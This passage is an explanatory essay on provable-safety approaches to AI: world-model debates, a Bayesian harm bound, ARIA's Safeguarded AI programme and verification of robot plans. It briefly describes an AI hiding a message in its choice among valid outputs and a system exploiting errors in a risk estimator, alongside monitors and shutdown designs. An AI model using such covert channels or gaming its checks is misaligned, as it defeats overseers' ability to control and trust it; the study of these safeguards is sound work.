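Dalrymple and colleagues then reply to the third step by pointing to the most worrying scenarios, which involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans. If such a system is possible, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents that can pursue many goals supports part of this argument, since an observer can reconstruct a model from such an agent's choices. But the theorem allows large relative errors for rare events, and these events matter most for safety.

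Planning an attack also requires less knowledge than ruling out every attack, because an attacker needs only one method that works and can improvise when a plan goes wrong. An accurate model inside an AI system helps a verifier only if people can extract and check it, and they may have to do so before the system is dangerous. This reply is the weakest of the three because it shows that models good enough for some plans exist, not that anyone can build one good enough for a proof.

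Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing, for example, assumes that later conditions will resemble the tests. But methods differ in how much they assume. Proving that a program cannot open a network connection requires a model of the computer, while proving that its advice will never harm anyone requires a model of everyone who might follow it.

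Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality, and would rather examine specific threats directly. Moving the problem can still help, depending on how easily people can check the model's assumptions. Engineers can measure whether a tank leaks, for example, even though they cannot observe every future in which it might overflow.

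### Situations without precedent

Dalrymple and colleagues warn in a footnote that using powerful AI is itself likely to create situations that have never occurred, so one should assume conditions will change. They use this to argue against relying on tests, but it applies equally to a fixed world model. For example, a model of electricity demand that fits today's customers may fail once AI systems buy power for millions of households.

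Their design therefore includes a runtime monitor and a backup system that can bring the machine to a safe state. They also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period leaves less time for the world to change and makes the proof easier. But the effects of a harmful action, such as releasing a chemical, may last long after the approval ends and the system shuts down.

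Hatfield-Dodds welcomes runtime monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless" if people really had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", but not of the design, because the proof covers the real system only while its assumptions hold.

Ammann also considers the approach suitable only for AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A system that can do this could cause harm through a mechanism missing from every model that people had audited, so even a perfect proof would not rule out the harm.

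### What would the guarantees cover?

Some of the disagreement is about what the advocates promise. Dickson thought they expected to prove failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 paper requires only a quantifiable bound on the probability of failure. The reply corrects Dickson's description of that paper, but a 1 percent bound depends on the world model just as much as a bound of zero does.

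Dickson also asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes using cryptographic authentication to tie the proof to a particular system, and hardware that people can trust to be free of tampering. For the tank, this would mean checking that nobody has replaced the verified program or drilled a hole in the side.

An AI system might also hide harmful information in an output that passes the check. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, the choice among them can carry a ten-bit message, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The system can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit per request. But many useful tasks have no unique solution, so Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

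The most serious disagreement is about scope. Ammann considers the approach promising for electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that many narrow applications, each with its own model and specification, could together cover a wide range of tasks. Even then, a general-purpose assistant would have no guarantee for an open-ended conversation.

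The DNA machine shows how narrowing a specification can make it provable. Hatfield-Dodds read an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro as requiring a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, which would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro, who also co-authored the 2024 paper, replied under Ammann's post that they had meant a proof that the machine can make only sequences on a list drawn up by a biosafety board. That is a realistic specification for a machine, but the safety of the sequences then depends on the board's judgement.

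### Bounding harm across many models

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that uses many theories of the world instead of a single model. It blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm. Each theory starts with a prior weight. After every observation, Bayes' rule raises the weights of theories that predicted it well and lowers the others. The updated weight is the theory's posterior probability.

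Suppose a car's controller considers an action under three theories about the road:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Film of water | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Black ice | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The posterior-weighted average risk is about 3.5 percent, so a rule that allows up to 5 percent would permit the action. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest risk among the plausible theories. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, the film of water is kept because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049, but black ice is excluded because 0.02 is less than 0.05. The bound is therefore 20 percent, and the controller rejects the action. With α = 0.01, black ice is kept too, and the bound rises to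 90 percent.

If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof resembles the argument about the gambler's total. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior weight. The posterior then always exceeds α, so the true theory stays in the plausible set and the highest risk in the set is at least the true risk.

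The result still holds when conditions change, because a theory can describe a whole sequence of events, such as a dry road where it later starts to rain. But one of the theories must describe the real sequence correctly, including the probabilities of any changes, so the guarantee doesn't cover rain if none of them includes it.

Nobody knows the true theory's prior weight, so choosing α requires a guess. If that weight is one in a million and δ is 1 percent, α has to be below one in a hundred million. The plausible set may then include very strange theories, and a single one that predicts disaster is enough to block an action. For independent observations from an unchanging distribution, Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that doesn't require choosing α. This bound holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't include an estimate of how much.

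They tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too large. The payouts depend on one of 1,024 hidden settings, all equally likely at the start, so for δ = 5 percent the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the method performed much like the ordinary weighted average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the method to the weighted average at values of α that permit useful work.

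Even a safeguard that uses the true theory fails if it permits too much risk per action. A 10 percent risk at every step compounds to about 93 percent over the 25 steps of a game.

The open problems that Bengio and colleagues list include limiting excessive caution, calculating the posteriors for realistic theories, finding the most cautious plausible theory quickly enough, and allowing for errors in a neural network that estimates the risk. An AI system that proposes actions might learn to exploit such errors. The method replaces the single world model, but it still requires a specification because the calculation needs a definition of harm.

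### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to put the 2024 proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, published in early 2024 with Dalrymple as director, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

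In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained a change of plan. The agency had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI systems to use the programme's modelling and proof tools. Dalrymple now expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, and thought probably no applicant would be worth funding. ARIA stopped the competition. It also widened its plans for the tools, which had focused on controllers for physical systems, to include software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

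Ammann, by then the programme's director, set out the new plan in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million intended for machine learning went to the tools. Ammann says the plan changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

Some evidence supports the choice of cybersecurity. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, verified software such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. AI-written proofs should make such work cheaper. Ammann intends to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. Some of these systems would combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the combination.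 Separately, monitors would check whether observations fit the mathematical model and alert people to anomalies.

The programme has moved towards systems whose environments people can describe fairly well, the kind critics had expected formal methods to work on. It has also given up, at least for now, on the agreement that would have required powerful AI to pass through a gatekeeper. These changes don't show that guarantees for general-purpose AI are impossible, though, since neither of Ammann's reasons concerns a failed proof or model. The programme's funding runs until the end of 2027.

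### Learned models and checks on robots' plans

Other researchers are trying to base guarantees on models learned from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyse. The difference between the two models would be measurable, so a proof could allow for it. The proposal is still largely a research plan, though earlier work has produced some of its components.

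*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) presents a working method for robots that learn from camera images. A network compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts how the numbers will change. Conformal prediction then bounds the errors in these predictions and the errors of a second learned program, which checks whether a state violates a constraint. The planner chooses actions that remain safe for every error within the bounds. The method also tests whether the robot is still in a region that the training data cover. This provides a probabilistic guarantee for a learned simulator without anyone having to interpret the simulator, but the bounds still depend on the calibration data being representative.

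Better predictions don't necessarily make a learned model safer. Ma and colleagues describe a car turning left across traffic. The most likely future may be a clear road, but whether the car should accelerate can depend on a pedestrian who might be hidden behind a parked van. A model trained mainly to make likely or realistic predictions may leave the pedestrian out. Yu (2026) adds in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors can enter through a system's observations, memory or evaluation of outcomes, and can persist when the model learns from its own results.

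Language models now write plans for robots, and a separate program can check a plan before the robot moves. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) surveys several such systems, including Safety Chip and SafeGate. Safety Chip translates instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "never open the gripper before the cup is on the table", and removes any proposed action that would violate the requirements. SafeGate rejects unsafe commands before a language model turns them into code, then uses an SMT solver to check conditions such as when the robot must abort.

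However, the solver checks only the formula it receives. The survey cites a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether their meaning was accurate remained unresolved. *As You Wish* (2026) uses one language model to plan missions for farm robots and another to write the logic for checking them. This can catch a mistake that only one of them makes. If both translate "keep off the wet field" as a rule about a single field when two are wet, the plan passes the check and the robot drives onto the other wet field.

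*EvoPlan* (2026) applies temporal logic to both the written plan and measured records of how the robot and its surroundings move. This can reveal that a robot passed too close to a person even though every step of its plan looked safe. As with any monitor, this works only if the sensors detect the person.
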